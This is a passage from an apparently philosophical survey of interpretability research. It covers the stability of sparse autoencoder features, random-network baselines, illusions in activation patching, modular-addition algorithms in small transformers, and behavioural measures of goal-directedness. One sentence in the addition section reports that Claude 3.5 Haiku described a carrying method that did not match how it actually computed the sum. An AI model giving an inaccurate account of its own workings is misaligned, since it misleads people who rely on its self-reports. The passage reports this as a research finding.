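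Absorption also shows a limit of comparing seeds. The same penalty favors absorption in every SAE trained with it, so SAEs with different seeds could all contain the same error. Changing the seed is like repeating one of Perrin's experiments with a new batch of grains, while his thirteen methods relied on different phenomena. The transcoder features that closely matched single neurons are better evidence in this respect, because the neurons existed before anyone trained a transcoder.

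### Features in a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. A language model described a sample of 100 entries from each SAE, then tried to tell from the descriptions where each entry was active. In many settings, the scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained ones, particularly for larger models. When the researchers replaced each token's input with fresh noise, the scores fell almost to chance.

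The likely reason is that text has its own structure, and a random network preserves much of it. An entry that responds to a single word is easy to describe whether or not the network has learned anything. In the random networks, entries tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained networks they responded to a wider range in later layers. Heap and colleagues do not rule out that SAEs find more in trained networks, but they argue that high scores do not show this.

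Stability is a better test here. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many descriptions still scored well. This is the best evidence that stable features reflect something the network learned. Otherwise, it is hard to see why runs with different seeds would produce the same features for a trained network but not for a random one.

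### Agreement that was built in

Some apparent agreement between SAEs arises because the runs shared a starting point. Archetypal SAEs restrict each direction to a mixture of real data points, and their inventors reported that they were very stable. But *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out that both runs in the comparison started with identical dictionaries, so the comparison could not show that different starting points lead to the same result. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used a single seed for all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, which probably explains some of the matches that other researchers had found between layers. The comparison by Ghosh and colleagues may have the same problem. In two of their three example pairs, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely if the runs had started from different weights.

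Some methods do make SAEs more stable. The original design, which penalizes the sum of the activations, had almost no unstable features in the GPT-2 experiment, but it captured only 83% of the variation in the layer, compared with 89% for the newer design at similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this tradeoff by pooling features from many runs, keeping the ones that recurred most often, and training briefly again. This produces a better tool, but because the method selects features that recur, their stability is not new evidence that they are real.

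Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, fix the order in which the entries are learned and prove that, under certain conditions, this recovers the true features exactly. The proof assumes that true features exist, which an instrumentalist doubts.

### Do different networks agree?

Researchers cannot directly compare directions in one network with directions in another, so they usually compare which inputs each network represents similarly. For example, given 1,000 captioned photographs, they can find the ten photographs nearest to each one in an image model's activations, and the ten captions nearest to its caption in a language model's activations. If three of those captions belong to the ten nearest photographs, the overlap is 30%, while chance would give about 1%.

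In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues used this kind of overlap to argue for the Platonic representation hypothesis. The hypothesis is that as networks become more capable, their representations become more alike, even across images and text, because they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested how much of the trend could be due to chance. Larger models can score higher on some similarity measures for purely statistical reasons, and picking the best match among many layers can also raise the score. They measured how much similarity remained after shuffling the inputs so that they no longer matched across models. After they corrected for these effects, most of the growth in overall similarity disappeared, but larger models were still more alike in which inputs they represented as neighbours.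 Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a real trend when it is applied to the best match across layers. They consider overall convergence an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that networks with random weights were more similar to each other than trained networks were, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a measure of overall similarity that runs from 0 to 1. The paper concludes that the similarity remaining after training comes from shared architecture and data, not from convergence on reality. The result does show that a high score means little without a baseline. But random networks may be alike because they all pass on their inputs with little change, and trained networks could lose that similarity while gaining a more interesting kind.

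The objection about shared data is stronger. People chose what to photograph, and other people wrote about similar scenes. An image model and a language model that both group dogs together may have learned to do so from how people frame photographs and name things. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest hypothesis, that networks converge on a model of whatever generates their observations. For most current networks, that includes the people who made the data.

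A realist can reply that people have a word for dogs because dogs resemble one another, so human data may reflect divisions that exist in the world as well as those people impose on it. That seems right for dogs, but it's less clear for categories such as "weed" or "furniture". Networks trained on recordings that nobody selected or described would be a better test, though people would still have built the sensors.

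The objection counts against the claim that any capable network would have the same features. A single network's features could still be real even if no other network shared them, so realism about those features is unaffected.

Convergence would also be weak evidence for particular features. Rotating all of a layer's activations leaves the distances between them unchanged, so each input keeps the same nearest neighbours. Two networks could therefore have identical patterns of similarity between inputs even if there were no fact about which directions are the features.

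### Invented, sampled or cut differently?

Dictionaries may disagree for at least three reasons. The features that do not recur may be artifacts of the SAE. The network may have many more features than a dictionary can hold, so each run finds a different sample. Or the real structure may be a subspace (a set of directions and all their mixtures) that different runs divide differently.

Researchers have found that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an SAE can capture a shape like this with a few directions that together span all of it, or with many dictionary entries that each cover a small part. In the second case, one run might divide the circle into five arcs and another into seven. Few of the arcs would match, but both dictionaries would describe the same circle.

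These explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Training more SAEs | Adding an unmatched feature to another run's dictionary | Comparing groups of unmatched features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | New features keep appearing | Helps no more than an arbitrary extra direction | Groups have no more in common than chance |
| Sampled from a larger set | New features eventually run out | Improves reconstruction, because something was missing | Groups need not have anything in common |
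| One subspace, cut differently | New features can keep appearing | Helps little, because the information was already there | Groups span the same small subspace |

The simplest version of the sampling explanation, in which every feature is equally likely to turn up, fails. If any two runs shared 42% of their features, a feature from one run would have about a 1% chance (0.58⁸) of being missing from all eight others. Paulo and Belrose found that 35% were missing. They also found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow, whereas larger samples from a fixed set should overlap more. Sampling could still be part of the answer if some features are far harder to find than others, and the missing "make sure" entry suggests that small dictionaries leave out real features.

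Gerasimov and colleagues favour the subspace explanation. They built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs found roughly the same plane. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs also occupied much the same subspace.

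However, that subspace takes up the equivalent of about 60% of the layer's dimensions, so a random direction would already have about 60% of its squared length inside it. A match between subspaces of two or three dimensions would be far more convincing.

Lim and colleagues argue against this explanation, citing evidence that matched features are active on the same tokens. But that evidence concerns the features that recur across runs, while Gerasimov and colleagues use shared subspaces to explain the ones that don't. Both could be right if all runs find some of the same features but each divides other regions in its own way.

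Stitching would help explain why some features don't recur. Leask and colleagues moved features between dictionaries of different sizes, but the same procedure would work for two dictionaries of equal size trained from different seeds. If adding an unmatched feature improved the other dictionary much more than adding an arbitrary direction did, the other run would have failed to learn that feature. If it didn't, but a few of the other dictionary's entries could together reproduce the feature's activity on new text, the two runs would have divided the same structure differently. If neither happened, the feature would probably be an artifact of the SAE.

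## Does changing a feature show that it is real?

Two dictionaries can contain the same direction even if the network never uses it. Researchers test whether the network uses a direction by changing it and observing the output. Hacking's entity realism requires this kind of evidence, which is usually much better than a correlation. But an intervention can succeed even when the explanation behind it is wrong.

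### Information, use and error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three conditions for saying that a network's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Suppose the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation only makes sense if something in the model represents parts of speech and can misrepresent them.

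A probe tests only the first condition. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be in the left or right half of a maze, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which half it is in. If a probe that reads the activations has an average loss of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the cheese's location. In symbols, the information is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z and H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations h are known. The probe's expected loss is never smaller than H(Z|h), so subtracting that loss from H(Z) gives a lower bound on the information.

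A system can easily carry information about something. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that tree rings carry information about a tree's age without any mind. A network's layers often keep nearly all the information in the input, so a powerful enough probe could read the number of walls in a maze from them even if no later layer uses that number.

Harding would test for use by removing the information and checking whether the network gets worse at its task. Nobody knows how the later layers read the information, so the edit has to defeat every plausible probe, not just the one the researcher trained. The edit also has to leave all other information intact. In "The man with the children waves at us", the verb is singular because "man" is. If researchers erase the information about which nouns are singular and the model stops preferring "waves", the model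 seems to have been using that information. But the same edit may have damaged the information about which noun goes with the verb, which alone could explain the failure.

Harding would test for error by correcting the activations. If researchers change them so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, and the model then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, the model had misrepresented the word. In the maze experiments, researchers instead introduced an error by planting a false cheese signal, and the mouse ran to an empty square.

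*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the third condition, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. A network can represent a word correctly and still fail because a later layer handles it badly. That is true, but the condition is still useful to a realist because it helps determine what a state represents. A state's response to a yellow gem is a mistake if the state stands for cheese, but correct if it stands for yellow things.

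### Three ways to change a network

In ablation, researchers run the network on some inputs, then run it again with one part of its internal state set to zero or to its average value. If the outputs get worse, that part affected them. The damage may be quite general, though, since later layers might never have received a zero there. If nothing changes, the part may still matter, because other parts can make up for its loss, as happened with Llama's six "an" neurons.

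Patching replaces an internal state with one from a different input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give an example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Researchers run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are, since general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce the specific wrong answer that the researchers predicted.

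Researchers can also patch a single direction. Suppose two units have activations (2, 1), so the value along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 2. If the value on the other input is 3, they add (0.6, 0.8) to the activations, which gives (2.6, 1.8). This raises the value along the direction to 3 and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged.

In steering, researchers add a fixed amount of a direction to the model's activations while it processes ordinary inputs, as they did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. If the output changes as expected, the direction can influence it, but this doesn't show that the network normally uses the direction that way. Conversely, Joshi and colleagues mention directions that a probe reads accurately but that don't reliably steer the model.

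### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction makes the stronger claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. It requires a map that translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing the network and then translating the result always gives the same answer as translating the change and then running the algorithm with it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes causal abstraction as a common language for interpretability. Researchers have used the same theory to study weather patterns and human brains, where a few large-scale variables also stand in for many small ones.

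The usual test is an interchange intervention, in which researchers patch a state from one run into another and check whether the output matches their prediction. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes *x* + *y* and then adds *z*. Researchers run it on 1 + 2 + 3, but copy in the state that supposedly holds *x* + *y* from a run on 4 + 5 + 7. If that state does hold *x* + *y*, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12.

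| What the copied state holds | Output |
|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| *y* + *z* | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| *y* alone | 1 + 5 + 3 = 9 |
| The finished total | 16 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis. The choice of inputs matters, because if the second sum had been 4 + 5 + 6, the first two rows would both have predicted 12. Researchers therefore repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's, a percentage called the interchange intervention accuracy.

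The state may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often look for it with distributed alignment search. They use gradient descent to find directions for which the swaps produce the results the algorithm predicts, then measure accuracy on new pairs. The danger is that the search optimizes for a match with the algorithm's predictions, and that match is later counted as evidence.

### A patch that works for the wrong reason

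Makelov and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a network that outputs the number it receives. For an input *x*, its three hidden units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The first unit varies but has no effect, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch from a run on 5, along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the starting values (1, 0, 1), which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the patch had replaced the number, yet the third unit, which carries the number, still holds 1. The patch used variation in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, to turn on the second, which is normally inactive.

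They found something similar in GPT-2 Small, a language model. If Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, the model should name Mary. Earlier work had traced how the model keeps track of which name came first, and had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributed little. But distributed alignment search found a direction there, and patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the whole MLP strengthened the preference by 8%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

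A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name, and patching still reduced the preference by 127.5% after a similar removal. The method can therefore find a direction that the model uses. But an MLP can contain many misleading directions. This one has 3,072 neurons and outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activations have no effect on later computation.

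Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, regard this as a fact about how networks store information rather than an illusion, and they argue that the check also rejects good directions. By their calculation, even the third unit's own direction fails the check in the three-unit network, because the part of it that affects the output moves the output only to 1.8 instead of 5. That result depends on how the part is scaled. Scaled to length 1, it moves the output to 5, but so does the matching part of the misleading direction, so the check can't distinguish the two directions in such a small network.

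Makelov and colleagues accept that their labels are artificial in the small network, because rotating its hidden layer could swap the roles of the misleading direction and the third unit. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the calculation.

Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP patch made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they count as failing to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer that several parts of a model often share a signal, so a part that moves the model's preference halfway is important. Whether an edit works through a normally inactive pathway matters to a realist, whose claim is about what the network does when nobody is editing it, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model.

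### Thousands of explanations for one network

Even when an explanation passes every test, other explanations may pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Logic gates can compute this in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

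The network had two hidden layers of three units, so the researchers could test every part of it. They found 85 circuits (parts of the network) that each computed XOR perfectly when everything else was removed. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates. They then started with two algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

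As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out an explanation either.

XOR has only four possible inputs, though, so an explanation can easily fit by luck. More inputs give a wrong explanation more chances to fail, and Méloux and colleagues did find fewer valid explanations when they trained one network on several logic gates at once, up to four. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody can run this kind of exhaustive search on a language model, so it is unclear how bad the problem is there.

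Some of the surplus comes from redundancy. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), two units, A and B, both copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is. A circuit with only A gets every answer right, and so does one with only B. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't decide between them, and each omits half of the mechanism. But if researchers also set A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, while the explanation with only B predicts 0. Only the explanation with both units correctly predicts the result of every such intervention.

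So part of the solution is to try more kinds of intervention. Joshi and colleagues use the analogy of two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Until someone tries the right intervention, the evidence supports several explanations. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which intervention that is.

### When the map does the work

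Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it if the map between the two can be arbitrarily complicated.

The main assumptions are that every input leaves a different pattern of activations in each layer, and that each layer could hold activations leading to any possible output. The map can then identify the input from the activations, look up what the algorithm would do after a swap, and write back activations that produce that answer. The map itself carries out the algorithm, and the network could be doing something else entirely. This problem is close to Newman's objection to structural realism.

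The experiments went further than the theorem, because complex maps fitted even networks that could not solve the task. Sutter and colleagues used the Mary and John task with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million weights. With complex maps, interchange accuracy was 100% on models with random weights. The largest model began to solve the task only around step 3,000 of its training, but the most complex map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage they tested, including before training began.

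However, the maps failed on sentences with names that were not in their training data, which suggests they had partly memorized the names. Researchers can catch this kind of false success fairly easily by testing the maps on new names. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited set of examples or that it would work on new ones.

One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This does help, since in the largest model the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but cannot formally explain why it should favour linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself. The restriction also assumes an answer to the disputed question of how networks store information. If a network stores something non-linearly, a linear map may miss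 it.

### What a dead salmon can teach

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. Using a standard analysis, they found places in its brain that seemed to respond, but they had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. At the usual 5% threshold, a thousand independent tests on pure noise will produce about 50 false findings.

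*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has the same problem, often in a harder form. A method's result may be far better than chance but no better than its result on a random network, as happened with SAE descriptions. The paper recommends repeating the analysis on many randomized copies of the network. If none of 100 copies does as well as the trained network, the *p*-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

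The paper applies this to probes that tell positive film reviews from negative ones. On the trained BERT, probes beat guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than on 100 random copies. For parts of speech, they did significantly better only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the numbers that represent each word before the first layer and remains after passing through random layers.

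Researchers also tested whether a small Pythia model has a map of the world. A probe accounted for about 45% of the variation in places' latitude and longitude using only the numbers that enter the first layer. Randomizing the layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. So the model does build some spatial structure, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

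Random networks are a good control for claims about what training added, but they help less in choosing between two explanations that both work only on the trained network. The paper favors treating explanations as useful models, but it accepts that a network might implement one particular algorithm. It argues that a realist who claims a network does this needs evidence that excludes the alternatives.

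Preferring simpler explanations helps most when a complicated map has enough capacity to memorize, and least when a network has redundant parts. A realist should probably ask for a simple map that researchers fixed before the final test and that works on new inputs but not on a random network. An explanation that meets all of these demands could still have a rival, but it would have avoided the known ways of passing the test too easily.

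### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition, the kind used on a clock face, comes closest to meeting these demands. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that had learned the same kind of addition with 113 numbers instead of 12. They found that it treats numbers as angles. With 12 numbers, the method for adding 9 and 5 would work like this:

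1. Turn each number into an angle, at 30° per hour, and store its cosine and sine. For 9 (270°) these are 0 and −1, and for 5 (150°) they are −0.87 and 0.5.
2. Combine them using the rules cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* and sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*. The results are 0.5 and 0.87, which belong to an angle of 60°, or 2 o'clock.
3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of its distance from that angle. The right answer scores 1.

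The neighbouring hours score 0.87, close to the right answer's 1. Adding a second set of angles, at 150° per hour, widens the gap, because the right answer then totals 2 and no other hour scores more than 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five such frequencies.

Removing any of these five frequencies made the network worse, while removing the others did no harm. During training, the network first memorized its examples and much later, quite suddenly, began to get new sums right. By tracking the five frequencies, the researchers saw the trigonometric method developing gradually before this sudden improvement.

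Step 2 was harder to explain, because it requires multiplication, which a rectifier does not do. Nanda and colleagues showed that the middle layer's outputs behaved approximately like products of sines and cosines, but they did not show exactly how the rectifiers produced them. Andrey Gromov (2023) wrote down weights that solve the problem in a network whose units, unlike those of most networks, square their inputs. Squaring makes the multiplication easy to explain, because (*u* + *v*)² contains the product 2*uv*.

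### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then found that some networks use a different method. They call the method above the "clock" and the other one the "pizza". A pizza network starts by averaging the two hands. The midpoint between the hands for 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, at 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock again.

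If *w* is the angle for one step, the midpoint of the hands for *a* and *b* lies at the angle *w*(*a* + *b*)/2, at a distance of |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| from the centre. The midpoint may instead lie on the opposite side of the centre, but doubling the angle removes the difference. A network can approximately double an angle without multiplying, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t* and two rectifiers can compute each absolute value.

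Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) gave a fuller account of pizza networks in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. Each neuron compares the midpoint with its own reference angle φ, and the rectifier removes negative results. The neuron then adds to the score of each answer *c* in proportion to cos(2φ − *wc*). If the reference angles are spread evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons approximates an integral, much as adding up thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. The integral equals

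⅔ |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The last factor is the clock's score for each answer. The pizza's weakness is the factor before it, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The hands for 9 and 3 point in opposite directions, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock and gives no direction. With 113 numbers, the hands are never exactly opposite, and other frequencies can help when they are nearly opposite.

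Both kinds of network can answer every sum correctly, so their answers alone can't distinguish them. But the pizza account predicts that the network's margin for the right answer at a given frequency will shrink for certain differences between the two numbers, and the clock account does not. Zhong and colleagues used this and other tests to classify networks. Networks with ordinary attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) tended to be clocks, those with their attention held constant tended to be pizzas, and some mixed the two methods.

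This is probably the clearest case for realism about what a network computes. Researchers can measure the angles, count the frequencies, and use a formula to calculate how strongly the network should favour each answer. Perrin had a theory like this, but most research on features lacks one. The claim that a network uses the clock method predicts the answers of both kinds of network equally well, even though it is true of only one kind.

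The right level of description is still open to argument. Gavin McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the apparently different solutions are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, in which each group of neurons narrows down the possible answers and the network combines the groups. This need not conflict with the earlier work, because two networks can share a general strategy and carry it out differently. A realist can accept both descriptions as long as each could have turned out false.

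### Why large models are harder

Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can check all of them. They can also use the mathematics to work out which algorithms to look for, and the network performs no other task. A language model has far too many inputs to check, and it uses the same parts for many tasks. For most of these tasks, such as judging whether a joke is funny, nobody has a list of candidate algorithms.

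Researchers have proposed several explanations of how language models do even ordinary addition. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized models arrange numbers along a helix, and argued that the models add with a version of the clock method. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024), who studied some of the same models, instead described a "bag of heuristics" in which many neurons each apply a narrow rule, for instance to numbers in a certain range. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers and found one pathway that approximates the answer and another that computes its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer instead described the standard method of carrying the one.

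These accounts could describe the same kind of mechanism at different levels of detail, since many narrow rules might together carry out something like the clock method. The models' mistakes could help distinguish the accounts. If one pathway finds the last digit and another finds the rough size, damaging the rough-size pathway should often produce answers that are off by exactly ten. There is no particular reason to expect that pattern from a loose collection of rules.

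## Can a goal be measured from behaviour alone?

Researchers had to look inside a network to work out how it adds numbers. Goals seem different, because people attribute them to one another every day without looking inside anyone's head. Dennett's intentional stance is to judge such attributions by how well they predict behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a score, which is how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

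### A mouse at a fork

Suppose a mouse comes to a fork where cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. It can smell which side the cheese is on, and it goes to that side 90% of the time. Someone guessing at random would give each side a probability of 0.5. Someone who thinks the mouse wants cheese will expect it to choose the cheese side, but still has to say how often, since a mouse can want cheese and still make mistakes.

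MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of competence. At each level, they assume that the mouse chooses as randomly as it can while still getting the amount of cheese expected at that level, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of competence. In this simple case, the probability of each choice is proportional to e^(β*U*), where *U* is the value of the outcome (say 1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese) and β is the mouse's competence. With β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and with β = 1.1 it picks the cheese side 90% of the time. They then use the β that best predicts the mouse's choices.

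The score is the average gain in log-probability over random guessing. For this mouse it is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

| How often the mouse picks the cheese side | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.53 |

A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time gets the same score as one that seeks it 90% of the time, because neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of making the score negative when the system does worse than chance.

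Longer tasks allow higher scores. Over ten separate forks, the 90% mouse would score 5.3 bits. Doubling the value of the cheese does not change the score, and a system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect. A bottle cap also scores zero for any goal, because it can do only one thing and no goal can predict its behaviour better than guessing.

A system's behaviour sometimes fits another goal better than the one it was built for. MacDermott and colleagues tested agents in a small grid world with a cliff and enlarged the target area in steps. The agents' scores for "reach the target" as a goal fell as the area grew, because more ways of moving would have reached it anyway. But the scores stayed high when an algorithm searched for the goal that best predicted each agent's behaviour. The agents always went to the nearest target squares, so "reach those squares" described them better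 than "reach the target".

### Stones, black holes and cream cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no score of goal-directedness based on behaviour can be objective. Some of their objections concern goals that a system cannot reach. A stone that wanted cheese would behave like any other stone. Similarly, a mouse that wants cheese has no best strategy in a maze with no cheese, so it wanders like a mouse that doesn't want any.

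The score is zero for both the mouse and the stone, but this does not show that either lacks a goal. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, and say that the score measures how much evidence a set of observations provides for a goal. An experimenter who suspects that a mouse wants cheese can put some in the maze and observe the mouse again. No such test would work for the stone, but failing to detect a stone's desires is a minor flaw in a measure.

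Other goals are met whatever the system does. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, searching for the black hole looks the same as moving at random. Rajcic and Søgaard think the score depends on how one sets up the model. If every move has the same value, the score is zero, because the goal gives no reason to expect one move more than another. But if entering the black hole from the left and from the right count as different outcomes, a mouse that always turns left scores a full bit for wanting to enter from the left. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a more general version of this problem. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards doing what it does, so somebody has to decide which outcomes to count.

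It is harder to say how finely to specify a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, or any cheese, or cheese now but not tomorrow. Each extra condition defines a new goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell a goal from the same goal with one more condition. Experiments can test many of these conditions one at a time, for instance by replacing the cheese with cream cheese, but some condition will always remain untested.

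A trained network's weights are fixed, so every behavioural experiment on it has a definite result, even if nobody ever runs the experiment. There may still be no fact about which short description of all those results is the network's goal.

The last objection is that goals are harder to measure when several agents reason about each other. Suppose two mice compete for the same cheese. If the first turns away from it, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just bad at following a scent, while the first may be reasoning about the second in the same way. The causal models used to calculate the score do not allow this kind of circular influence. Game theory has methods that do, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This seriously limits what anyone can measure in practice, since AI agents often deal with people and with other agents.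 But the difficulty doesn't show that agents lack goals, just as being unable to calculate the path of every molecule in a gas doesn't show that the molecules lack paths.

### Does relying on a model make a measure subjective?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They don't object to such scores as one tool among others, as long as the people using them are open about the assumptions.

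A measurement can rely on a theory without being subjective. Perrin's measurements also relied on theory, but they could have disagreed with one another and didn't. Once the mazes, the choices and the outcomes that count are fixed, anyone who does the calculation gets 0.53 bits for the mouse. The score describes a relation between the mouse, a goal and a set of situations, but relations can be objective. For example, there is a fact about how fast a train is moving relative to the station.

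The comparison with Perrin also helps Rajcic and Søgaard's case, because his methods all estimated the same number, whereas the score for a goal changes with the situations the system is in. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical systems can get very different scores if a different first move takes them into different parts of a maze. Exner's speeds for drifting grains had a similar problem, which Einstein solved by finding a better quantity to measure. Nobody has yet found one for goals, so Rajcic and Søgaard are right that current scores don't give a fixed measure of a system's goal-directedness. But they have not shown that a better measure is impossible. If the strength of a preference in one set of mazes reliably predicted choices in very different ones, that would be good evidence against them.

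### Wanting and blundering

Even someone who knew exactly what a system would do in every situation might not be able to tell what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those rewards into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*). They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

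For example, a mouse that always goes to the cheese might be any of these:

- It wants cheese and is good at getting it.
- It hates cheese and always picks the option it likes least.
- It wants nothing, and its planner sends it to the cheese regardless of any reward.
- It wants only to make the exact moves it makes, and never thinks beyond the next one.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest account doesn't help. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any account of the mouse must contain enough information to reproduce its behaviour, and the last two contain hardly anything else, so no account can be much simpler than these. The second is the first with two minus signs added. They argue that the account of a human being that most people would find reasonable, with its particular wants and biases, is likely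 to be much more complicated than these empty ones.

In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. Most people would call this a bias, but the purchases alone don't rule out that the buyers have unusual preferences about prices.

Choosing between such accounts requires an assumption about the planner. MacDermott and colleagues in effect assume that a system's mistakes are random, which makes a systematic mistake look like a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann think that people can agree about what others want because they share assumptions about what is roughly rational, and that nobody could have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone.

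The theorem shows that behaviour does not settle what the mouse wants, but this leaves open whether there is a fact about it. A realist can reply that the mechanism might settle the question, since a mouse that compares outcomes and picks the best works differently from one that follows a fixed list of moves. The mechanism may not distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that hates it. A machine that minimises a cost function and one that maximises a value function can be the same machine with different labels, so these two accounts may not really be rivals, although the labels would still matter to anyone who wanted to help the mouse.

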